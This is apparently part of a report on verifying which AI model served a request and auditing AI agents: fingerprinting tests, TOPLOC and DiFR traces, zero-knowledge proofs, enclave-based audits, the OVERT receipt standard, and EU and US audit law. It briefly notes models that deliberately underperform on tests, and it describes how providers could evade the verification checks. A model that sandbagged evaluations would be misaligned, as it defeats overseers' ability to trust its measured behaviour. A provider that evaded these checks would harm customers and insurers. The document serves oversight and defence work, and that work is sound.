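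Newer tests do better by comparing the suspect service with one the customer already trusts, such as the developer's own. *KBF* (2026) probes the limits of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions tested across 16 commercial endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With only 16 such comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for honest providers whose undocumented settings change their outputs. These settings shift the whole batch of answers, so the method corrects for that shift and then looks for individual answers that still seem unlikely.

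Long conversations may weaken these tests. According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a model can take on the textual fingerprint of another model whose writing appears earlier in the conversation. A reseller could start a conversation with the genuine model and switch to a cheaper one later. This matters for the shop because agents tend to have long conversations.

These methods are of little use to an insurer in a dispute about events in October. The methods need many answers, and the $450 request may be only a few dozen tokens long. They also describe the service on the day of the test, and a provider that switched models in October could have switched back by November.

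### Repeating the computation

A provider can leave better evidence by recording a trace of the computation while the model runs. A verifier with the same weights can then repeat part of the computation and compare the result with the trace. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed a trace small enough to store. Most of them work at Prime Intellect, which trains models on other people's computers and therefore needs such a method.

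To choose the next token, a model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so storing the final list would take 8,192 bytes per token. TOPLOC instead samples the final list once every 32 tokens and keeps only the 128 largest numbers and their positions. It stores these as a polynomial, a formula that returns the right number for each position. A polynomial through 128 points needs 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and a divisor that shortens the positions takes two more bytes, so each stored trace is 258 bytes. The traces for a 2,000-token answer take up about 16 KB.

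The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model in a single pass. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted machines, with verification up to 100 times faster than generation. The verifiers could check random batches without the machines' owners knowing which ones.

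Random checks work well against frequent cheating. If a provider uses an unapproved model for 20% of its answers, an auditor who checks 20 random answers has about a 1% chance of missing every substitute. If the provider does so for 1% of its answers, that chance is 82%. But to settle one disputed refund, the insurer needs the trace of that particular answer, and the provider must have given it to someone else in October. Otherwise, the provider could load the approved model in November and compute a perfect trace.

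### Setting a threshold between noise and substitution

Two computers running the same model can produce slightly different numbers even when nobody has tampered with either one. A processor rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model was asked the same question 1,000 times, with random word choice turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

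The verifier therefore has to tolerate some disagreement. Computers store such numbers in a form like scientific notation, where the exponent gives a number's rough size and the remaining digits, the mantissa, refine it. Rounding rarely changes the exponent of a large number, so TOPLOC's main measure is how many of the 128 exponents differ between the trace and the verifier's own run.

| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
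|---|---|
| Ran the right model and prompt, on various processors and software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

When Ong and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in place of the approved 70B model, all 128 exponents differed every time, compared with at most 28 in honest runs. Any threshold from 28 to 66 separates honest runs from every other row in the table. The researchers chose 38, which leaves some room for hardware they hadn't tried. A threshold of 20 would have rejected some honest servers that implemented one step differently, and a threshold of 70 could have missed the taco instruction. Two further thresholds, applied to the mantissa, caught a provider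 that computed with 16-bit numbers when the verifier expected 32-bit ones, even in cases where every exponent matched.

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed detections. However, they chose the thresholds after looking at the honest results, so those results could not have produced false alarms. A test on new hardware with the thresholds already fixed would be more informative. Ong and colleagues also say that 8-bit computation differs only slightly from 16-bit, so the change a hosting company would be most tempted to make to save money produces a difference close to the noise.

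With differences this small, a verifier needs statistics over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, needs no trace at all, because the text itself is the evidence. When a model chooses a token, the software gives each candidate a score, adds random noise and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. A verifier who knows the seed can add the same noise, and it then picks the same token as an honest provider more than 98% of the time. For the remaining tokens, it measures how far apart the two choices are:

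```
difference = (verifier's token: model score + T × noise)
           − (provider's token: model score + T × noise)
```

Here *T* is the temperature, which sets how much randomness to allow. If the verifier's token totals 12.1 and the provider's totals 12.0, rounding could easily explain the difference of 0.1. If the provider's token totals 7.3, the difference is 4.8, which would be surprising from an honest machine. The verifier averages the differences over a batch and compares the result with averages from honest machines. Karvonen and colleagues focus on thresholds that at most 1% of honest batches exceed.

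For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, 1,000 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly at a 1% false-alarm rate. Detecting a subtler shortcut, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took 10,000 tokens. Even with 10,000 tokens, the standard version of the test missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. If an auditor checked 1,000 honest batches a month, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about ten false accusations. Repeating failed checks would remove the chance failures, but not those caused by unusual hardware, which would recur.

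Someone also has to decide which setups count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the right weights on Hugging Face's software and checked it against vLLM, a different program. The average difference was 0.06, not counting tokens that the verifier's settings excluded outright. The 4-bit version averaged 0.05, so a threshold on this average that accepted Hugging Face's software would also have accepted the 4-bit model. They sensibly left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest group, but a provider that used that software could fairly object.

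They also tried the method on five commercial services running Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's and SiliconFlow's scores were consistent with what they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Inspection showed that Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older conversation format and an older built-in instruction, which probably explains much of their difference. A bad score is therefore a good reason to question a provider, but it doesn't prove that the provider used a cheaper model.

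### Text first, trace afterwards

A matching trace shows that the approved model can process this text and produce these numbers, but not that it wrote the text. The hosting company could use a small model to write the answer and then run the approved model over it once to make the trace. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a more compact trace called Activation-DiFR, argue that such a cheat gains nothing because it still has to run the correct model. That seems too optimistic. They also write that a model often processes finished text three to five times faster than it writes new text. This speedup reduces the compute needed for verification, but a cheat that only processes the text could use it too and keep much of the saving.

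Token-DiFR largely closes this gap, because the answer has to be the one the approved model would have written with that seed. The customer or a third party should choose the seed, because a provider might otherwise try many seeds until it got the short answer it wanted from the approved model.

Several 2026 papers challenge the idea that a verifier must tolerate noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduced outputs exactly on four types of NVIDIA processor. The verifier needs to know the hardware, the software versions, how the provider split the work among processors, and the batch size (the number of requests the server handled together). Most of these stay fixed, but the batch size changes with other customers' traffic, so the provider has to record it. *EigenAI* (2026), a vendor's paper, describes software that removes the variation on the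 provider's side. A verifier can then require an exact match, which leaves no tolerance for a dishonest provider to exploit.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives a reason to prefer exact checks. It found that rounding errors in a common 16-bit format are too large for inexact checks to give meaningful guarantees, and it demonstrated an attack that exploits the margin these checks allow for error. TOPLOC uses the same format, but the two results are compatible because TOPLOC compares only the largest numbers, which rounding disturbs least. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses rounding errors to identify the software and processor type from prompts and answers alone, which could help an auditor check a provider's claims about its hardware.

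### Proofs that don't need the weights

TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to have the weights, so an insurer can't use either method on a closed model such as Claude. A zero-knowledge proof removes this requirement. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, the provider's software produces a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the prompt. The insurer checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. The insurer also needs no threshold, because the proof covers exact arithmetic.

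*NanoZK* (2026) shows how a provider's software can prove each layer of the model separately, so different machines can work on different layers at the same time. The software also publishes a hash of the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The verifier checks the layer proofs, the links between them and the commitment to the weights. Each layer adds about 6.9 KB to the proof for models whose lists are up to 768 numbers long. The lists in Llama 3.1 8B are 4,096 numbers long.

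Producing the proofs is slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed a system called DeepProve on GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a larger model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs about how developers trained a model, but its measurements are a useful comparison. The tests ran on different hardware, so their times can't be used to rank the systems.

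| Model | Work covered by the proof | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2 7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Smallest model tested, 0.125 billion parameters | 512-token training challenge | 16 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
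| Largest model tested, 13 billion parameters | 512-token training challenge | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |

Checking a proof is much easier than generating one. The proof for Llama 2 7B was 183 KB and took 2.4 seconds to verify. Generating a proof for the 13-billion-parameter model took only about eight times as long as for a model about a hundredth of its size, which is encouraging for larger models.

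*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles models with 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the layers. The provider commits to the whole computation before it learns which layers it must prove. Registering one model took 5.4 hours, and a single run of another took 13.9 hours. About 97% of that run time went to running the model in whole-number arithmetic, so faster proofs alone wouldn't shorten it much. Sampling should catch a provider that replaces the whole model, but it could miss a change to one layer.

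Methods that need less computation prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a protocol that takes milliseconds and produces a proof of about 3.4 MB, but it reveals the activations and weights along one path through the model, so some of the weights don't stay secret. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and demands proofs only after receiving the answers. The provider proves how far each answer is from what the claimed model would have produced, using a measure that allows for ordinary rounding, and the auditor judges many answers together. This is practical for catching a provider that cheats regularly, but it wouldn't show who wrote the $450 request.

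A six-minute proof would be excessive for every $80 refund but could be reasonable for a large disputed payment, particularly because the provider can produce it later if a witness holds the prompt, answer and seed from the original run. The insurer would still need someone it trusts to confirm that the commitment belongs to the approved model, as it would for the weights digest in a TRACE record.

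### A test inside attested hardware

Knowing which model ran is useful only if someone has tested that model. Developers often publish safety scores, but outsiders have trouble checking them because developers don't want to share their model's weights and auditors don't want to share their questions, which a developer could train the model to answer. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the model, the questions and the scoring code inside an enclave, an isolated virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts.

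The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation before encrypting their material and sending it in, as a phone does with Private Cloud Compute. The enclave's software runs the test in a sandbox so that neither the model nor the auditor's code can interfere with the measurements. It then publishes one overall result, with an attestation, in a transparency log and shuts down. The auditor never receives the weights, and the developer never receives the questions. Both have to trust the hardware maker, which is Amazon in the prototype.

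The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B quantised to 4 bits on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three tests: general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclave couldn't use a graphics processor, so it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a graphics processor running the same model without quantisation. In the paper's table of costs, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. The paper's introduction and conclusion give the figure as 21.7, but that ratio fits an ordinary processor without the enclave, which cost $2.61.

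Most of this overhead comes from the prototype's hardware. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with its own protected mode, the protection reduced tokens per second by less than 3% when the processor handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. Schnabl and colleagues think a production version on such processors could bring the overhead down to about five times. Larger models are still a problem because the protected mode Schnabl's team considered worked on only one graphics processor at a time.

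The paper describes a signed result that covers a measurement of the enclave's software, a hash of the model, a hash of the test's code and questions, and the score. But in the pseudocode, the step that creates the attestation lists the hashes of the model and the test and omits the score, which the enclave publishes separately. The omission is probably a mistake, because the pseudocode for using the model later does include the score. Still, a system built exactly as listed would produce a valid signature that didn't cover the score, so someone could publish a better score alongside it.

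### From the tested model to the deployed agent

Schnabl and colleagues also try to link the test to later use. A second enclave, which serves customers, hashes the model the developer loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the tested model's. It then signs each answer together with the model's hash, the prompt and the test score. If the shop's agent used such a service, the insurer could have a signed statement that the tested model, given this prompt, wrote the $450 request. The insurer would have no such statement if the shop had sent that request to another service.

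The design also allows the tested model to differ from the deployed one. An enclave may be too small for the full model, so a developer can test a quantised copy and deploy the original. An attestation shows that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 51.4% on general knowledge and the full-precision model on the graphics processor scored 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. The toxicity rates were 2.4% and 2.6%, or 12 and 13 answers out of 500. If an insurer's limit were 2.5%, the tested copy would pass and the deployed model would fail. That difference of one answer could easily be chance, so a test against a limit that close to the result needs more than 500 prompts.

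A correct signature also doesn't make the test good. The quantised model scores 51.4% if every answer in the wrong format counts as an error, and 57.4% if those answers are excluded. The signed hash identifies the scoring rule the auditor used, but people can still disagree about which rule measures knowledge. When the questions are secret, only the auditor and the regulator who agreed on them can judge whether they are suitable. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately do badly in tests, which a signature can't reveal either.

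The shop's insurer wants to know whether the agent will respect a $100 limit, which none of the three tests measures. The auditor could write a test in which 500 customers plead for larger refunds. Even if the agent made no improper requests in that test, its true rate of improper requests could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 60 in 10,000 conversations. That rate might be acceptable, but only with a working gateway behind the agent.

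The test would also have to include everything around the model. In the prototype's toxicity test, the only built-in instruction was to be helpful and respond to the user. The shop's agent has its own instructions, a refund tool and perhaps a memory of earlier customers, while the enclave starts each session with no stored data. The signature on each answer covers the prompt, so an insurer could compare the agent's instructions with those in the test. The insurer could also see what a tool returned to the model, if that text was part of the prompt, but not what the tool did.

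An auditor could put the whole agent in the enclave with a simulated payment processor, and add hashes of the agent's instructions, tools and settings to the signed result. At the prototype's speed, a test in which the agent wrote a million tokens would take more than six days. The result would also cover only the version tested. If the shop later corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions, their hash would change, and the insurer would have to decide whether the test still counted.

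## OVERT and the law: who counts as independent and what must be recorded

Trust in a countersigned log depends on who holds the second key, and trust in an attested test depends on who chose the questions. OVERT (Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust) is an open standard with rules about who may do such jobs. GLACIS, which sells software for controlling AI agents, published version 1.0 on 25 March 2026. The summary in GLACIS's *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026) states that "Self-attestation is not compliant" and requires the attesting party to be structurally independent of the organisation it reports on.

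Software that follows OVERT writes a signed receipt for each decision. According to GLACIS's *AI attestation, explained*, the receipt records the decision as Permit, Deny, RequireApproval or Shadow and gives a reason. The shop's $450 refusal would be a Deny, so a checker could distinguish it from a network failure. Emirdag's format doesn't allow that distinction. OVERT's signatures and log use much the same building blocks as AIREP and Traefik. Prompts and answers stay inside the operator's systems, and only hashes and signed receipts leave.

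### Four levels of assurance

GLACIS's *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* sets out four attestation assurance levels (AALs). The notary in the table is the component that signs receipts.

| Level | What it demands | What the shop's insurer would get |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The operator declares its controls | The shop's word that it has a $100 limit |
| AAL-2 | The controls run on the path of each request; receipts are optional | Some sign that the gateway is refusing requests |
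| AAL-3 | Every governed decision gets a signed, chained receipt from a notary the operator controls | A Deny receipt for the $450, signed by the shop's own notary |
| AAL-4 | The notary is outside the operator's control, and an independent assessor verifies the claim | A Deny receipt that another party signed, and an assessor's findings |

Only AAL-4 fits the standard's starting principle. AAL-1 is called self-attestation, and at AAL-3 the operator still controls the signing. GLACIS recommends AAL-4 to regulators and insurers but accurately places its own product at AAL-3, because the product uses a single notary that the operator controls. However, GLACIS's *The OVERT standard for AI governance evidence* claims, without naming a level, that a third party can check the evidence without trusting the operator. At AAL-3 a third party can check the signatures, but an operator that controls the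 notary could still rebuild the whole chain, as it could with halo-record.

GLACIS also describes the top level, AAL-4, in two ways. In the launch post, *We Couldn't Ship Our Own AI* (2026), chief executive Joe Braidwood calls it "hardware-rooted", but the documentation defines it by who runs the notary. A shop could own a server with a security chip, and an outside notary could use an ordinary server, so an insurer offered AAL-4 evidence should ask which meaning applies.

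### What the sample receipt contains

Version 1.1 followed on 11 June. GLACIS's *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026) includes a sample receipt for an AI assistant that drafts medical notes. The receipt records that the software evaluated 14 rules, triggered none of them and allowed the action. It contains no policy version or hash of the policy's text, so a checker can't tell which 14 rules the software evaluated. A mock-up in the company's May sales material included both, so the omission may be limited to this sample.

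The sample has a field for network state, which AIREP's core format and TRACE's example lack. The field's value is a hash, and nothing in the sample indicates whether it covers firewall rules, open connections or both. The sample identifies the model only by name, although it includes a hash of a program.

The receipt contains an operator's signature, a witness's signature and both public keys. It doesn't name the witness, so the checker has to find out from another source who owns the witness's key, as with AIREP.

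Like TRACE's example, the sample contains two conflicting dates. Its timestamp is 11 June 2026, but its epoch token, if read as milliseconds, gives the same time of day on 10 June. The error is harmless because this is demonstration data.

Version 1.1 also defines conditions under which the software writes no receipt instead of a partial one. A missing receipt could therefore be due to a fault, so a checker can't take it as evidence that nothing happened.

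### An independent notary that sees only hashes

OVERT separates the standard, the software that enforces the controls, the independent attestation provider that vouches for the receipts, and the qualified assessor who examines the operator's claim. Suppose the shop hires an outside firm as its attestation provider. The firm has its own owners, staff and signing key, so a lawyer would probably call it independent. The shop's gateway sends the firm a hash of each decision, and the firm signs the hash together with the time, so the shop can't later change its record of the $450 refusal without the change being detectable.

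But the firm can't detect a $450 payment that bypasses the gateway. It would also sign the hash of a Deny record for a refund that the shop had paid, because it can't read the hashed record and doesn't see payments.

The payment processor would be a much better witness in both cases, even though the shop pays it too. What a party can observe for itself matters more for evidence than who pays it. The attestation provider's fee still matters because the shop chooses the provider and can replace it, so the provider has little reason to insist on seeing the processor's records.

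Keeping the content inside the operator's systems protects privacy, since a hospital shouldn't send patients' notes to a notary. But as Abak warned about AIREP, anyone can still guess a refund amount by hashing each possibility and comparing the results with the recorded hash. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this, and GLACIS lists one (HMAC-SHA256) among the methods OVERT refers to. The checker would then need the secret from the operator as well as the record.

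An assessor can catch some of what the notary misses by visiting the shop, picking receipts at random and asking for the record behind each. OVERT requires safety claims to come with a sample size and a confidence interval. If the shop has 10,000 receipts and the assessor finds no fault in 300 of them, about 1% of the total, or 100 receipts, could still plausibly be faulty. This sample also leaves out decisions that have no receipt. A better assessor would also draw 300 payments from the processor's books and look for each one's receipt.

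Independence matters in hardware attestation too. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, warns that a compromised verifier can do as much harm as a compromised certificate authority, and it wants proper governance of whoever runs a verifier.

### Who wrote OVERT and who uses it

GLACIS wrote the first draft of OVERT and maintains the reference tools for checking receipts. Braidwood says the idea came from a therapy app he had built, whose model became steadily more agreeable over 20 to 50 exchanges and stopped challenging distorted thinking. He couldn't prove the app was safe on turn 47, so he didn't release it. OVERT would have helped only partly, because a receipt records which controls ran on turn 47 but not whether the model's answer was good for the patient.

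GLACIS has a clear commercial interest in OVERT, since at launch it was building two products around the standard, one of them the reference implementation. GLACIS's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026) lists three provisional US patent applications, two of them filed six days before OVERT's publication. GLACIS irrevocably promises not to assert its patents against anyone, including competitors, whose software conforms to the standard, but this does not protect those who build something similar outside it. One application covers deriving a signal for pricing insurance risk, so GLACIS evidently has insurers in mind.

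The policy also claims that no single company controls the criteria for conformance. But the promise covers versions published by GLACIS or a successor, and contributors send patent disclosures to a GLACIS address. The claim would be more convincing if an outside body with its own members controlled the criteria.

GLACIS has not named an independent adopter of OVERT in its launch post, its documentation or its May sales briefing, *Runtime AI Assurance for Healthcare* (2026). The briefing cites Singapore's rules for medical AI, British and American pilot schemes and the EU AI Act as signs of demand, but none of these is an endorsement of OVERT.

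### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

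Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. None of these articles requires a hash chain, a signature or a copy held by someone else. An operator could satisfy their wording with a text file that any administrator can edit. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's behaviour, but this doesn't cover an operator editing its own logs, because the operator is not a third party.

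Outsiders also have limited access to the logs. Under Article 21, an authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain the logs the provider controls, but these articles give insurers and customers no such right. If the shop's agent were covered, an insurer that asked in May about an event the previous October might find that the shop had lawfully deleted the log.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

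### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own framework

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The requirement applies to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The Senate's text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The shop is far outside the law's scope, but the company that made its model may be covered.

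The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Law firms describe the scope of the audits differently. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines compliance with the Act's obligations and the internal controls behind that compliance. DLA Piper (2026), quoting part of the statute, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe a narrower audit that covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is a developer's written protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

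On the narrower reading, how much an auditor can test depends largely on what the developer chose to write in its framework. If the developer promised to run cyber tests on a closed network, the auditor can ask for evidence that the network was closed, but a promise of only "appropriate isolation" leaves much less to test.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. METR and Redwood's investigators had no comparable legal right when they examined OpenAI's records. But legal access doesn't protect the records before the auditor arrives, so the audit would still benefit from an outside witness.

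SB 315's test of independence is mainly financial. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still hires the auditor, and must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days. The public will learn something about the findings from this summary, but probably not which logs the auditor checked or how.

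Like the yearly certificate, an annual audit may contain nothing about the event in dispute. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the NTIA, a US government agency, argued that AI companies should have to prove their claims throughout a system's life.

### California: a register of auditors

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. As enacted on 9 September 2026, it requires a state agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The Act doesn't itself require any company to have an audit or keep a log.

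OVERT's independence rules are more detailed than the descriptions of the Illinois law. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, but a reasonable audit fee alone doesn't count. It also may not evaluate a system that it materially designed or operated for the client. If the shop ran GLACIS's controls, this rule would probably stop GLACIS from auditing them. Anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area during the past 12 months can't work on the audit.

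The final text bars auditors from accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. This is weaker than earlier drafts, which would have barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of these rules.

The provision most useful to an outside checker requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. An auditor who received only hashes, or only records that the client's staff had selected, would have to disclose this if it was material. However, the report goes to the client, and the Act doesn't require publication, so the insurer would have to ask the shop for a copy.

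Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. An auditor's copy of a log would expose later changes, but only changes to the records that the auditor collected.

To register, an auditor supplies its certifications and a description of its methods, from which it may redact trade secrets. Registration doesn't test the auditor's skill, and the state must display a notice that it isn't an endorsement. Under a companion law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency will designate independent verification organisations with demonstrated skill in assessing AI risks, and must take its first steps by 1 January 2028. An early version would have helped certified developers in court by presuming that they had taken reasonable care. The official summary of the enacted law includes no such benefit, so developers have less reason to seek a certificate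 or to shop for a lenient certifier.

### Promises by the developers

Several large developers have already promised outside checks, though none of these audits has started. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. If a company can choose its auditor and define the auditor's task, it could keep the promise by having only its paperwork audited.

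The other promise could produce better evidence. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). These pledges do not show whether any evaluator has since received access, or to which systems.

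The terms of that access will determine how much the evaluators can verify. Unlike METR and Redwood's investigators, an embedded evaluator could run its own searches while the records are fresh. It could also store the latest hash of each log outside the company every hour, making it a witness as well as an auditor. This would work only if the company let the evaluator export hashes without approving each one and report mismatches even if the company objected.
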